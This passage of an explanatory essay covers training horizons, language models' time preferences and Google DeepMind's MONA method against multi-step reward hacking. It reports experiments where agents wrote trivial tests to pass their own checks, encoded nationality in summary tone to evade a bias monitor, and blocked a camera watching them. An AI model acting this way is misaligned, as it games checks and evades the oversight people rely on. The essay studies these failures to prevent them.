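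The policy in the game is a single number, the probability of defecting, so these agents have no goals about the future in any meaningful sense. The experiment measures the training horizon, which was longer than γ implied. Any selection among trained models can lengthen the horizon in the same way. A company might train ten versions of a chatbot on single conversations and keep the one whose users are most likely to return a month later. The chosen chatbot's training horizon would then be at least a month, even if every version used γ = 0 and never saw a second conversation. Carlsmith says such outer loops of selection may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, depending on the details.

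### Time preferences of language models

If γ did shape how far ahead a trained model cares, the effect might show in the model's choices between sooner and later rewards. Researchers have put many such choices to language models, nearly always about money. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues offered models either $1,000 now or a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model valued the same as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, the delay halves the value of money. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve and fitted an exponential one poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale, although this comparison leaves out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

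Reinforcement learning uses exponential discounting or, for most language models, none at all. We would expect a hyperbolic curve if models had learned from text how people talk about money and waiting, but not if they had simply taken over the γ from their training. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports that one model, when asked about its answer, said it had no preference of its own and had estimated a typical human discount rate. Models' accounts of their own reasoning can be wrong, but this one fits the hyperbolic curve.

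Studies also differ on how patient models are. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used delays from one month to 50 years and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard psychological questionnaire and found that models discounted less steeply than people. The discount rate in the hyperbolic formula, κ, was about 0.013 per day for people and below 0.005 for the models. At these rates, a reward 100 days away keeps 43 per cent of its value for people and at least 67 per cent for the models. Newer models and different questions could both contribute to the reversal. Reasoning step by step made a model with 4 billion parameters more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient.

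Some models may have no stable time preference to measure. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the size of the later reward, and most models' choices followed no consistent pattern of discounting, even for several models that reason before answering. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years for someone who needed the result within one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter model chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones chose correctly in at least 95 per cent of cases.

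The researchers could also change the small model's preference without further training, so the γ it had been trained with stayed the same. They added a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it was answering, which multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4.

Even a stable discount curve would be hard to compare with γ because the units differ. A γ of 0.95 per turn can't be applied to money that arrives in a month unless we know how many turns the model counts as a month. It also isn't always clear whose preferences the answers express. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose between $100 now and a later sum on behalf of a user, and converts the answers into an annual interest rate. This may measure a model's advice well, but a model can give patient advice without wanting anything for itself. These studies tested finished models, so they can't separate the effect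 of γ from the rest of training. A direct test would train copies of one model with different values of γ or different episode lengths and compare their choices afterwards.

### MONA

Some researchers want to shorten the training horizon on purpose. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, addresses multi-step strategies that earn high reward in ways the designer would not want. It illustrates the risk with AlphaGo's "Move 37", which top Go players at first took for a blunder. Their confusion was harmless because the reward in Go is simply winning. Where the reward is flawed, people might not be able to tell whether an equally baffling strategy is brilliant or is exploiting the flaw.

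MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Each action is credited only with its own immediate reward r^I and with an approval r^A, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. In the policy gradient, the update becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t \left(r^I_t + r^A_t\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This is ordinary training with γ = 0 and an extra reward. The researchers let the agent complete an episode, then split the recording into single steps and train on each as a separate episode. In the corridor, continuing from place 1 would get no credit from the reward at the far end, but it would get credit if the overseer knew that the corridor led somewhere worthwhile.

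With perfect approval, the agent loses nothing. If the approval equals the value that an expert policy μ could expect from the next situation, then

$$r^I_t + r^A_t = r_t + \mathbb{E}\,v_\mu(s_{t+1}) = q_\mu(s_t, a_t)$$

so the agent learns to pick the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. By a standard theorem, doing this at every step gives a policy at least as good as the expert's. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent.

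Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive, when choosing an action, to control any later situation or reward. They trace which variables lie on a causal path from the action to the rewards credited to it. Under ordinary training, every later situation and reward is on such a path. Under MONA, only the immediate result, its reward and the overseer's approval are on one, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer.

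### Three tests of MONA

In two of the three experiments, the agent was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each episode had two steps. In one of these experiments, a programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem and received a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and received a reward for passing its own tests, with a small penalty for length. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. MONA used the same rewards but didn't let the reward for the program influence how the model learned to write tests. Over ten runs of each method, models trained with MONA received lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

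In the other language task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time and the applicant's finances only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In five runs, ordinary training exceeded this while hardly ever triggering the monitor. The model had learned to describe one nationality's finances in a more negative tone and to decide by the tone. The model trained with MONA averaged about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not change its decisions.

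The monitor contributed little to this. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. The model already tended not to mention nationality. The MONA agent stayed honest in this task mainly because the reward for the decision was never applied to the summary.

In the third test, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four grid pushes boxes into a hole for a reward of 1 each. A camera ends the episode when it sees the first box go in, but the agent can block its view with one box and then push in both. Episodes last up to 50 steps. The approval came from the value function of a policy that pushes in one box and leaves the camera alone. As the researchers lengthened the horizon from one step, the agent blocked the camera more often. When blocking the camera took more boxes, they could lengthen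 the horizon further before the agent did so. A designer who doesn't know what the exploits are therefore can't know how long a horizon is safe.

These tests are good evidence that a short training horizon keeps agents from learning multi-step exploits. They don't measure how far ahead the agents' goals reach, because they measured behaviour in the kind of task the agents had trained on, which offered nothing to pursue beyond the episode.

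### Costs, limits and a follow-up

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less reward than one trained ordinarily, because it can learn only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. It would be unlikely to find AlphaGo's Move 37, for example. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of January 2025, because of the lost reward and because overseers could still detect and correct most exploits.

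MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough to check. A shorter horizon does not always produce a lower return, either. In a small example in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes one worth −91. A short-sighted agent could similarly take the first stage of a long exploit by chance.

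Whether approval keeps the training horizon short depends largely on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried letting a frozen model make the decision from the agent's summary, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would decide by nationality. The loan decision again affected how training reinforced the summary, so the training horizon was back to two steps.

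MONA therefore conflicts with Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings, which depend on simulated consequences. Farquhar and colleagues reply that misleading a customer in one conversation is a single-step problem, and that feedback based on outcomes encourages multi-step ones. They would leave outcomes out of the approval and rely on better oversight to catch single-step deception. That oversight would have to be much better than the immediate ratings given by Liang and colleagues' customers.

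Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and to camera-blocking, and the difference between their estimates served as the approval. The table compares Heath's best run with the original results, which Heath took from the data released with the MONA paper:

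| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval mostly failed at the task. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath points out that an agent that can't do the task has little opportunity to exploit it. Most settings had only one run. The classifiers also had to learn what camera-blocking looks like, whereas MONA is attractive because the overseer doesn't need to recognise the exploit. It is still unknown whether a realistic overseer can supply enough foresight for MONA to be useful.

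### A short horizon as a safeguard

Carlsmith argues that short-sighted AI systems could help achieve goals that lie beyond their own horizons. Suppose you want to earn a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year but have no idea how. An AI that cares only about your immediate rating of its next suggestion could still get you there, if you can recognise a good next step. If you can't, the AI will produce plans that look good but don't work, which Carlsmith considers a much milder failure than a plan for taking power. He thinks short-sighted systems could do a good deal of AI safety research, such as finding bugs, running short experiments and drafting papers.

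He also lists reasons to doubt it. Some necessary tasks may be too hard for people to check. Someone could easily turn a powerful system with short-range goals into one with long-range goals. Competitors who train for long-range goals directly may get better results. And developers may be unable to give their models short-range goals, because they don't control which goals their models learn.

This last doubt applies most directly to MONA. The theorem about incentives describes what the updates favour, but a model may have acquired its goals elsewhere, for example in pretraining. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, citing an argument by Richard Ngo. If developers succeed in giving a model a character, it may pursue exploits that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. The overseer's approval in MONA could also encourage long-range goals, because an overseer who approves steps that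 will be useful next year gives the same reward to an agent that wants approval and to one that wants next year's result.

Developers want some goals to be long-range. A company trains a chatbot to be harmless on single conversations, but it wants the model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. Carlsmith uses this example to show that current safety training already aims at concerns that outlast the episode. The model could refuse by following a simple rule against helping to build bombs, without caring about the future. But if it refuses because it cares about the people who would be hurt, its goal horizon is at least ten years.
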